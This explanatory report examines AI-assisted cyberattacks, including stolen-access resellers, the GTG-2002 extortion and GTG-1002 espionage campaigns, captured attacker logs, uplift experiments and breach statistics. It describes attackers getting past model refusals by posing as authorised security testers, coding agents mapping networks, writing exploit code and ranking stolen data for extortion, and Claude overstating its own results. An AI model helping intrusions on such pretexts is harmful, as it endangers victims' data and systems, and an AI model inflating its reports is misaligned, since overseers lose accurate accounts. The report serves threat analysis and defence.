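Criminals also sell stolen access through brokers and resellers. A reseller collects keys and login sessions from many victims and switches to new ones as the old ones run out. Its customers may be hackers or people who want cheaper access. Anthropic sees the stolen accounts but may learn little from them about the people sending the requests.

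GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different AI model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Another criminal could then use a customer's account.

Blocking a stolen account may not end the theft, because some of the criminals' fake applications stay on the victim's computer and collect new login sessions after the victim resets the old ones. The victim has to remove the software as well as change the password. Anthropic advises people to buy AI access only through authorised channels.

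### Other companies and open-weight models

Blocking Claude also achieves little if another model will do the same work. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic took this as evidence that the researchers had not unlocked any of Fable's special abilities.

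Companies can't easily compare how well their safeguards work, because the industry has no agreed measure of how serious a failure is. Anthropic is drafting one with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other partners. Under the draft, the seriousness of a bypass depends on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Verified defenders who use Claude through Google's cloud service have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

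Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model privately. No provider then sees the requests or can close an account. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people can train it further on their own machines.

Restricting a powerful model helps less as other models catch up. Anthropic's draft measure gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw before then would have greatly helped an attacker, but the same answer would add nothing today because ordinary scanning tools find the flaw. When Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected defenders, it said it wanted them to fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached criminals.

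### What potential victims can do

Organisations can make their own networks harder to enter, whichever model an attacker uses. Anthropic says the attacks in its September 2026 report relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen credentials, unpatched equipment, exposed services and deceptive emails. GTG-2002 had relied on similar weaknesses. Fixing known flaws promptly would remove some of them. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, makes a stolen password less useful.

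The general methods were "familiar", but a fix did not necessarily exist for every flaw. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group in the same report, had AI agents search network equipment for unknown flaws and got more than a dozen possible findings in one month. An organisation can't install a fix that the manufacturer hasn't made, but it can limit what an intruder reaches after getting in, for example by giving each account access only to the systems its owner needs.

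Organisations also have less time to respond. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late. Looking for known malware may not help much either, since a Russian espionage group in the report used agents that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Unusual behaviour, such as an employee's account suddenly opening hundreds of files, may be a better warning because spotting it doesn't depend on recognising the malware.

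AI keys need the same protection as other important credentials. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme who still use keys to replace them at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys even at the lowest level of access. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for three weeks. Weekly replacement might have limited that to one week at most, provided they could not steal the new key too.

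To protect itself against data extortion, an organisation also has to make its files harder to take. It can delete records it no longer needs and restrict where its computers may send data. Anthropic requires controls on outbound connections for the two higher levels of its verification programme. In a hospital, such controls might stop a server from sending thousands of patient records to an unfamiliar address, even if an intruder already had an administrator's password.

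## How much the AI contributed, and how well that is known

Claude Code did a large part of the work in the extortion campaign, but that doesn't show how much difference it made. This difference, called uplift, is the extra speed, scale or depth an attacker gains from using AI. Measuring it would require knowing what the same hacker would have done without Claude Code.

### What uplift measures

Uplift is what AI adds to the help a hacker could get without it. Without AI, the person behind GTG-2002 could still have searched the web, used free scanning programs, bought stolen passwords or found a partner.

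In an invented example, a hacker breaks into a company and copies its files in two days, with an agent carrying out 90% of the steps. If the hacker would have needed ten days with ordinary tools, the agent made the attack five times as fast. If ready-made scripts would have done the job in three days, the agent saved only one day, though it still carried out 90% of the steps. If the hacker would have given up at the first locked account, the agent made the attack possible.

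The same problem affects a figure from Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign GTG-1002. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic said AI had performed 80 to 90% of that campaign. The figure measures the share of the work AI did. It doesn't show whether the spies could have done that work themselves, or how long it would have taken them.

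### Anthropic's argument

In its August 2025 report, Anthropic concludes that with AI a single operator can "achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". It bases this on the number of organisations involved and the range of the agent's work. One person apparently reached at least 17 organisations within a month, and the agent scanned for targets, wrote software, studied accounts and drafted threats. In the ransomware group Conti, different people did these jobs. Anthropic adds that a complex attack no longer implies a skilled attacker, because AI can supply expertise instantly.

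Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic claims only that such attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for an individual to carry out by hand. This is much easier to accept, because it implies that a lone hacker could have done the same things more slowly or less often. The comparison with a team suggests that a lone hacker could not have matched the campaign at all.

Anthropic's later statements make the stronger claim harder to interpret. In September 2026, it wrote that several recent attackers had sustained campaigns against multiple victims, which would have required many skilled operators "even just a year ago". But about a year earlier, Anthropic had announced that one person with Claude Code could do the work of a team. The later campaigns may have been more demanding, but Anthropic doesn't reconcile the two claims.

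There are several reasons to doubt that the agent replaced a whole team. The August report doesn't describe any new kind of attack. The hacker wrote the agent's standing instructions, including detailed methods, and ran the agent on an operating system made for security testing. Anthropic's announcement called the hacker "sophisticated", so they may have been able to do much of this without the agent.

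The number of targets doesn't establish how much the AI contributed either. Clop was already extorting many organisations at once in 2021, before coding agents of this kind existed. The comparison isn't exact, because Clop is a group and its campaigns exploit flaws in software that many organisations share. But it shows that an attacker can reach many victims quickly without AI if the same weakness works against all of them.

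The best evidence of how much the AI contributed would be the hacker's record before and after starting to use Claude Code. A rise from one organisation attacked per month to 17 per month would strongly suggest a large contribution, although other things might have changed too. It would also help to know how long each intrusion took, how many attempts failed and how often the hacker had to correct the agent. The August report contains none of this information.

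Despite these doubts, the AI may still have helped the attacker a lot. An attacker can gain a lot from doing familiar work faster, and reading stolen payrolls and donor lists used to take many hours. The evidence supports Anthropic's modest claim better than its comparison with a team.

### How far readers can check the account

The report's exhibits are simulations, so readers can't examine the hacker's real instructions or Claude's real replies. Much of their text consists of descriptions in square brackets, which stand in for the names of organisations, the sums demanded and the technical steps. There are good reasons not to publish the real exchanges, which might identify victims or teach other criminals. But readers can't use the simulations to test Anthropic's conclusions, only to see them illustrated.

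Even the real records would need checking, because an investigator who relied on the agent's summaries might overestimate the damage. In one simulated exhibit, the agent reports on a completed intrusion and lists what the hacker could now do, including destroying backups and altering customers' records. Anthropic doesn't say the hacker did either. Claude also frequently overstated its results in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic's investigators may have been able to compare the summaries with the output of the agent's commands, but the company doesn't explain how it counted the 17 organisations.

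Claims about what happened to those organisations became stronger as the news spread. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, the security specialist Schneier quoted Anthropic's announcement, in which the company said only that the hacker had "targeted" them. The Malaysian newspaper Daily Express, relaying a report by NBC News, wrote that the hacker used the chatbot to "research, infiltrate and extort" at least 17 organisations. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, likewise said in its statement *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait* that the hack "extorted at least 17 companies".

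Anthropic's wording doesn't support the claim that the hacker broke into or extorted all 17 organisations. Public Citizen also describes some of the stolen defence material as classified, but Anthropic said it was subject to export controls, which also cover much unclassified information.

Accounts of how long the operation lasted differ too. Anthropic's figure of 17 organisations covers only the last month, while Daily Express and Gizmodo describe a campaign of three months or more. Both could be accurate if the hacker reached all 17 in the last of those months, but Daily Express spreads them over the whole period.

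The estimate of how much the AI helped depends partly on whether the hacker reached the 17 organisations in one month or three. Over one month, the hacker would have reached a new organisation roughly every two days. Over three months, it would be one every five days, which a capable person might come closer to managing without an AI agent. The estimate also depends on what "reached" means, since scanning an organisation's equipment takes far less work than emptying its file servers.

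A victim could confirm that files were missing and that a ransom note had appeared. Police or court records might also show what the hacker had done before using Claude. But Anthropic chose not to name anyone, so such records are hard to connect to the case, even if they mention AI. The press accounts agree on the main facts, but they don't independently confirm them because they rely on Anthropic's report and on interviews with its staff.

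### Critics and the missing indicators

The sharpest public criticism followed Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise (technical traces of the attacker). According to CyberScoop, he also described the techniques as "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant known as Kostas T, who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". PC Gamer named Dan Tentler, another security specialist, among those who doubted Anthropic's account of how much of the campaign the AI had performed.

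Indicators let outsiders check a report against their own evidence. If Anthropic published the internet addresses an attacker had used, a hospital could search its records for connections from them, and a security company could do the same for thousands of customers. If they found matches, they could study the intrusion without relying on Anthropic.

Anthropic's Jacob Klein replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, which answers the complaint that it kept the information to itself. Private sharing may protect people without alerting the attacker, but it doesn't help smaller organisations outside those arrangements or researchers who want to test Anthropic's conclusions.

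The August report's account of the extortion campaign has the same weakness, because Anthropic says only that it shared indicators with key partners. In the same report, Anthropic did publish the shop address and a contact email for GTG-5004, the ransomware seller. It also published indicators with its September 2026 report, so outsiders had more information about the later cases.

Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques is a good argument against claims that AI has invented new forms of attack, but a weaker one against claims that it helps attackers. A security team that can detect every step of a familiar attack may still be overwhelmed if the attacks come ten times as often. Existing detections also protect only the organisations that have them and respond to the alerts.

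### Anthropic's interest in the story

Anthropic sells the tool the hacker used, so it has reasons both to publicise the case and to play it down. Saying that Claude Code did the work of a criminal team suggests that it could also do a lot for an honest business. The disclosure also supports Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously and draws attention to its team that catches criminals. Others can use the case too, as Public Citizen did when it cited the case as a reason to regulate AI.

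But the story is also embarrassing for Anthropic, which had to admit that a criminal used its product to steal patients' records and that its safeguards had not prevented this. The admission could worry customers, attract regulators and help a victim sue. A company inventing a flattering story would probably not say that it discovered the crime only after the thefts.

The basic facts are damaging for Anthropic to admit, which makes them more believable. Its judgement that the hacker used AI to an "unprecedented" degree is less damaging and makes the product sound powerful, so that judgement needs more independent support.

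Another statement in the August report serves Anthropic's interests more directly, by making the problem look like the whole industry's. The company says its cases "likely reflect consistent patterns of behaviour across all frontier AI models". The report presents no data from other companies to support this, but later evidence from attackers' own computers suggests that Anthropic was right.

### The OALABS logs

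The best independent record of a similar case comes from logs that a hacker left on someone else's server while using it to attack other organisations. OALABS Research, a group that analyses malicious software, describes the case in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026). The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, discovered the intrusion, copied the hacker's working folder before cleaning the server, and gave the copy to OALABS.

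The folder contained complete copies of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Because both had been running on the server, their logs were there too. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions, with the hacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. Other files included programs the agents had written and records of break-ins at at least 14 companies. The researchers had so much material that they had Claude build a program to help sort it.

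The hacker had stolen the Claude installation from a web developer. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the hacker copied the whole server to another machine. The earliest sessions therefore show ordinary work on websites. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the folder also held other stolen copies of Claude, which suggests that the hacker stole them regularly.

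Many of the hacker's instructions were vague. The hacker might type "recon this", meaning "study this target", and leave the rest to Claude. Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had got in and collected data. OALABS concluded that Claude supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the hacker seemed to lack.

The hacker's mistakes support this view. He asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. His carelessness about hiding his identity, together with his vague instructions, makes it plausible that Claude greatly increased what he could do, though it doesn't prove that he was a poor programmer.

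Claude refused nine times in those sessions and Codex once, so fewer than 1% of the sessions included a refusal. The hacker claimed to be an authorised tester, as GTG-2002 had, and could usually get past a refusal. The models he used, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, were at least one generation behind the best available.

Most of the refusals came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data. Agents that had written break-in code without objection often refused these requests because a genuine security test would not include selling the results. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion, selling the data or access to the networks, email fraud and direct theft. Claude also wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the companies by how much their data might bring in.

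The hacker also tried and failed to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. BGR reports that he never got past one of the refusals, over data from the personal accounts of an individual and their family. Claude pointed out that authorised tests don't target particular people in this way. The logs contain no confirmation that he made money from any of the break-ins.

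This case provides better evidence of uplift than Anthropic's account of GTG-2002, because outsiders could read what the hacker typed and see what the agent did next. Someone who writes "recon this" and relies on the agent for exploit code probably could not have broken into the same companies in the same way alone, though he might have broken into some with ready-made programs. The logs can't show what he would have done without AI, but they make it easier to guess.

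They also suggest that AI help with breaking in doesn't necessarily help a hacker make money. A dollar figure in a report is only an estimate, and the hacker still had to find a buyer, persuade a victim to pay or get into a wallet. GTG-2002 at least got as far as sending ransom demands, which may reflect more criminal experience.

The editor of OALABS, a software analyst, writes of being frustrated by wrongful refusals and opposes tighter restrictions on security work. The editor also believes that less restricted models, such as Kimi, could have done the same work. These opinions may have influenced the conclusions the researchers drew from the logs, though not the logs themselves. The case also came to light through recovered logs, which probably overrepresent beginners among criminals because careful attackers are less likely to leave logs behind.

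### Logs from more skilled attackers

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research arm, Talos, examines a larger collection of logs that several AI coding tools had left on attackers' machines. Talos found that how much AI helped depended largely on the attacker's existing skill. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked but were limited and hard to improve, while experts built highly effective systems for breaking into networks.

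One novice wanted software for flooding websites with traffic until they stopped working. The model wrote the basic tool, and the person appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. Once the purpose became clearer, the model repeatedly objected to further work. The person didn't understand the program well enough to fix it alone, so each time it broke they had to try to persuade the model to help again.

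Another operator resembled GTG-2002 more closely. This person, probably a French speaker, gave an agent a standing instruction file and approved 121 types of command in advance so it could work with few interruptions. The resulting software searched for vulnerable websites and collected passwords and other secrets from them. Talos judged the operator better at running intrusions than at programming. Some of the software's features didn't work as described, and Talos saw no sign of research into new flaws.

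In a third case, an experienced sender of bulk email used AI to build a system for testing tens of millions of old addresses. The sender often gave instructions as short as "u do it". The system partly worked, but the AI spent much of its time fixing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. Counting the tasks it completed would therefore exaggerate its contribution.

Talos and OALABS seem to disagree about how much skill matters, since the hacker OALABS described got into at least 14 companies without much skill. They may be counting different things as success. A beginner with an agent can apparently get into poorly protected networks, but needs other skills to keep a system running or make money from stolen data. If GTG-2002 was as sophisticated as Anthropic said, the AI may have helped a lot because the hacker knew what to ask for and could tell when the agent had gone wrong.

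### Experiments with and without AI

An experiment can provide the comparison that criminal cases lack. Researchers give similar people the same task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results. If they assign people at random, other differences between the groups should mostly cancel out.

Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran the closest experiment to this case for the UK's AI Security Institute (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). They recruited 157 people who were not expert hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three simulated attacks, each with several linked steps. Half could use AI models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and the other half worked without AI.

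AI made little difference. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks with or without it, and most of the measured gains were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could easily have produced them. The estimated gains were larger for novices than for people with a technical background.

| Estimated effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the share completing the easiest attack | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
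| Speed among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The table gives only limited evidence that novices gain more. Dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI leaves small groups, so a real effect can be hard to tell from chance. The speed comparison also leaves out everyone who failed.

Novices benefited most from AI at the beginning of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic knowledge and the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage at every step. Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts.

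A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, when they gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required almost no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in mainly when a program got stuck.

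The participants had used 2025 models as chatbots, while the researchers' follow-up used newer models as agents that could run commands themselves. Because both the models and the way they were used changed, the result doesn't show which change mattered more. In at least one case, an agent also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target system.

Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of the extortion campaign. GTG-2002 used a coding agent in the summer of 2025 or earlier. The first experiment tested models from roughly that period without the agent, and the second tested the agent with later models. Claude could therefore have helped the hacker much more than the first experiment suggests, and still less than Claude Code could help someone by April 2026.

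The challenges were also easier than a real network in that nobody was defending them. A real attacker might set off an alarm or lose access halfway through. But GTG-2002 could abandon a difficult target and try another, while the participants had to work on the challenges they were given.

### Who gains most

Other studies disagree about whether beginners or experts benefit more. Basque (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied 24 novices and 24 experts as they worked out how unfamiliar programs functioned, which is part of analysing malware and finding software flaws. Experts gained almost nothing from using a language model, but novices understood programs about twice as fast and reached the experts' level, mainly because the model summarised pieces of code for them.

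Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, found the opposite in a three-day contest, where experienced teams gained considerably from AI and less skilled teams did worse with it. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The 36 challenges required teams to break into systems or solve similar puzzles. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of those with AI completed one, compared with 46% of those without, according to Hack The Box.

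That gap doesn't measure uplift, because the organisers didn't assign AI to teams at random. Teams that already knew how to connect an agent to a hacking contest were probably more skilled or more motivated than the rest. The tasks also differed from Basque's. A beginner can benefit from a clear explanation of some code without being able to supervise an agent following a wrong idea.

More human involvement doesn't always improve the result, however. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people using AI in a live contest with AI agents working alone, and finds that the agents beat most of the human teams. Participants complained that the AI reasoned badly, invented facts and wrote code that didn't work. They came to trust it less, especially if they knew a lot about such contests. Some may have given up on the AI too early, or taken over work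 that it would have done better.

AI can also help defenders, which studies of attackers alone don't capture. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to identify fraudulent emails and 24 to recognise intrusions, with and without a language model. With the model, participants mistook fewer honest emails for fraud and missed fewer intrusions. They also improved when they later worked without it, which suggests they had learned from it.

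## Whether attacks of this kind became more common

In August 2025 Anthropic predicted that operations like the extortion campaign would become "increasingly common". Over the following year, Anthropic and outside investigators described many more cases in which an AI agent did much of the work inside victims' networks. More attackers were almost certainly using AI this way by the autumn of 2026, but there is much less evidence that this caused more breaches.

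Nobody keeps a count of such attacks. An AI company can see what attackers ask its models to do, but it often can't tell what happened to the victims. Investigators can examine a breached network, but the commands they find usually look the same whether a person or an AI agent ran them.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, less than a month after it announced the extortion case, Anthropic detected a spying operation that also used Claude Code. It attributed this campaign, GTG-1002, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

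The group had built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several Claude agents. One agent might map a network while another tested passwords. The software tracked the results, started the next stage, and could resume a campaign days later without anyone explaining the situation again. Like GTG-2002, the operators told Claude they were doing defensive testing.

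| Stage | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets |
| Looking for weaknesses | Mapped several targets' systems at once and identified possible flaws | Gave little or no guidance |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested the code for the attack | Approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of the credentials |
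| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |

In one example of data theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. It bases this partly on the speed of the activity, which reached several operations per second, far faster than a person could type.

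Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and didn't give the exact number or explain why the other attempts failed. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams. A few well-chosen victims may be enough for espionage, so the campaign wasn't necessarily a failure. But the group didn't get into most of the networks it attacked, even though it was well resourced and had automated most of the work.

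The campaign relied mostly on free, publicly available security-testing tools. The group itself built the software that connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic expected others to copy this approach quickly, since they wouldn't need to invent new ways of breaking in.

### The intrusions in Mexico

An outside company, the Israeli security firm Gambit Security, revealed the next large case. In February 2026 it reported evidence of AI-assisted break-ins at nine Mexican federal and state government agencies. The campaign ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. Gambit published a technical report in April.

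The attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They took 15.5 million vehicle records, along with what Gambit counted as 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so 195 million can't be the number of residents affected.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* gives a first-hand account of one of the intrusions, at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial systems, examined more than 350 of the attackers' files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote and ran the tools, while the GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish.

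The attackers got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and had Claude explore it. Dragos saw no sign that the attackers had been looking for industrial systems or knew much about them, but Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the industrial equipment and identified it as an important target. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to guess the password, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the industrial side by another route.

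Claude also wrote the main program the attackers used inside the network. The program had 17,000 lines and 49 parts, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that this took hours rather than the days or weeks it would traditionally have taken, but found nothing new in the techniques.

As in the extortion case, a person seems to have stayed in charge. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) quotes Gambit's chief strategy officer as saying that the AI produced thousands of reports on which internal systems the operator should attack next and which credentials to use.

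OpenAI told reporters that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. This appears to conflict with Dragos's finding that GPT models processed the stolen information. Both accounts may be partly right, because a model could refuse to help with a break-in but still summarise a stolen table if nothing indicated where it came from.

Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating Gambit's claims, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. This suggests that Anthropic had not stopped the campaign by itself, although it had lasted more than two months. Gambit had recovered the attackers' files, as OALABS did in the 14-company case. More careful attackers may have run similar campaigns without anyone noticing that they used AI, so there are probably more cases than have been published.

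The break-ins in the region continued. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an April 2026 intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation, part of a campaign that also affected government ministries in Mexico and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers' server had a web page for chatting with several AI models, and they had left the page open to the internet. Unit 42 seems to treat the campaign as a continuation of the activity Gambit had described, which would mean the bans in February didn't end it.

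Unit 42 links a second campaign, against Brazilian financial companies, to AI, but the evidence is weaker. The attackers tried nine versions of the same tool within two hours, and many of their files had names like those a language model might choose. A programmer working without AI might also save nine numbered versions, so this case may not belong in a count of AI-assisted attacks.

### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

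Anthropic's next collection of cases included four large hacking operations with very different aims.

| Operation | Attackers | Organisations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | No total published | Data from roughly 200 customers of one software provider and thousands of customers of another |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 |
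| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Email from at least eight organisations, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | Data or access from at least three |

GTG-50014 most resembles the campaign of August 2025, because the attackers stole data and threatened to publish it. Anthropic says they often used AI in a way that resembled vibe hacking, and may often not have understood the victim's network themselves. Besides taking over one company's cloud systems in three hours, they reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records.

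Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used its connections to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let someone into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In an attack on a different provider, Claude helped steal data from thousands of customer organisations.

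These numbers are much larger than the 17 organisations in the extortion case, but the affiliates reached hundreds of organisations through one supplier, while GTG-2002 apparently had to approach each target separately. Clop's campaigns had already shown that reaching many victims at once doesn't require AI.

The activist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. With Claude's help, the activist found an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, and used it to get into at least four sites. The activist also took from a campaign platform about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The stolen data went into a search service where anyone who found it could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

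The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, a success rate of at least one in three. This is the clearest success rate in any of Anthropic's cases, and it's higher than that of GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group with far more resources. The activist's targets may have been easier, because small political organisations rarely have the defences of a large technology company.

GTG-20006 attacked government, military and diplomatic targets, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole designs from companies that make drones and their components. It also compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to infect selected guests' phones and computers. Microsoft described this method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so at least part of Anthropic's account has outside support. In North Africa, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government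 technology authority.

Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports linking these attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that was active long before coding agents existed. This case shows an established group changing its methods rather than a new attacker appearing, although the group may now be able to attack more organisations.

GTG-10007 ran several projects in parallel, using a lead agent to divide the work among many others. The group extracted students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Thirteen more agents collected public military and government documents on a schedule. Most of the roughly fifty targets are not confirmed victims in Anthropic's account, and the group may only have looked for weaknesses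 in some of them.

### What the cases can show

Anthropic concludes that the way GTG-1002 worked has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The cases support this in that criminals, an activist and two countries' spies all used agents for large parts of their attacks. Some attackers also no longer had to build the software to run these agents, because free versions were available online.

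Comparing the number of cases with the year before would be a poor test of the forecast, because Anthropic publishes only selected cases and had improved its detection since August 2025. The cases show that this kind of attack spread to new groups, but not how fast it grew.

They also don't show how much worse the attacks became. Agents in several operations worked for hours or days with little supervision, but people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic says several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step, so an attack like GTG-2002's can do as much damage as a more automated one.

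### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues provide the only figures that compare one period with another. Their June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts covers March 2025 to March 2026 and records 13,873 uses of techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

The study's risk score, from 0 to 100, is the sum of scores for threat, help from the model and harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so the result is zero if any is missing. With addition, someone who built working malware but had no known victim can still receive a high score. This helps in deciding which accounts to investigate, but a high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded.

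The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers' use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and their use of it for automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%, while their use of it for phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up access) fell by 8.6%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from getting into networks towards working inside them.

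Most attackers still used AI to prepare. About 69% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned used it to help develop malware or other tools, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. GTG-2002 used Claude Code for lateral movement, so the extortion campaign was unusual even among the banned accounts. The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The 6.5% covers the full year, so it doesn't show whether lateral movement with AI became more common.

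Four in five of the attackers used Claude Code, which shows how common coding agents had become among them. But most of them did not necessarily use it to run an intrusion, since an attacker can use Claude Code just to write a malicious program, as a programmer would use it to write any other software.

### Other explanations for the rise

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic began work on a classifier for activity like the extortion campaign in August 2025, around the middle of the study, and improved its cyber classifiers again after GTG-1002. These changes could have helped it find dangerous accounts it would have missed a few months earlier.

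Another problem is that the researchers studied only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, choosing 832 with records detailed enough to identify the techniques used. An attacker who works inside a victim's network for days leaves a much fuller record than someone who asks for one malicious script. If Anthropic began investigating serious cases more thoroughly, more of them would have qualified for the study.

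A rising share also doesn't prove that the number of dangerous attackers grew. In an invented example, a company bans 300 accounts in the first half of a year, and 100 of them (33%) are medium risk or higher. In the second half it again finds 100 such accounts, but its sign-up checks now keep out many of the less serious offenders, so it bans only 180 accounts in total and the share rises to 56%.

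The score may have changed with Anthropic's detection systems, because it draws partly on the company's safety classifiers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used an earlier version of the same data, lists the number of detection hits among the signals behind the rating. A new classifier that produces more hits for the same behaviour could therefore raise an account's score. Outsiders would need the underlying records to check whether this happened.

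Verizon's version covered 793 accounts from the first eleven months. Fewer than 1% of those attackers were in the high or critical categories, so the increase from 33% to 56% in the "medium or higher" share was almost entirely a move from low to medium risk.

There may still have been a real increase, since models improved during the year and the growing use of AI for tasks inside networks fits the individual cases. But the size of the jump depends heavily on how Anthropic found, chose and scored the accounts, so it does not show that AI-assisted attacks rose by 70%.

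### Breaches across the industry

The American telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual report on breaches from the victims' side. It collects anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, the most in the report's 19 editions. That number depends partly on who contributes data, so it doesn't measure how many breaches happened worldwide.

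Phishing gives a rough test of whether greater use of AI leads to more successful attacks. Of the banned attackers' AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, 44% involved phishing. But phishing's share of the breaches in Verizon's data had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may help weaker groups write better messages without making those messages more successful.

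This is only a rough test. One kind of breach can become more common while its share stays steady, if every other kind does too. Verizon also doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where fluent messages may matter more. Still, the test shows why a count of attackers using AI can't replace a count of victims.

The figures for software flaws look more worrying. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches, making this the most common way in for the first time. Stolen credentials, previously the most common, fell to 13%. About a third of the banned attackers' AI-assisted techniques for getting in also involved exploiting flaws, and coding agents are good at the programming this requires.

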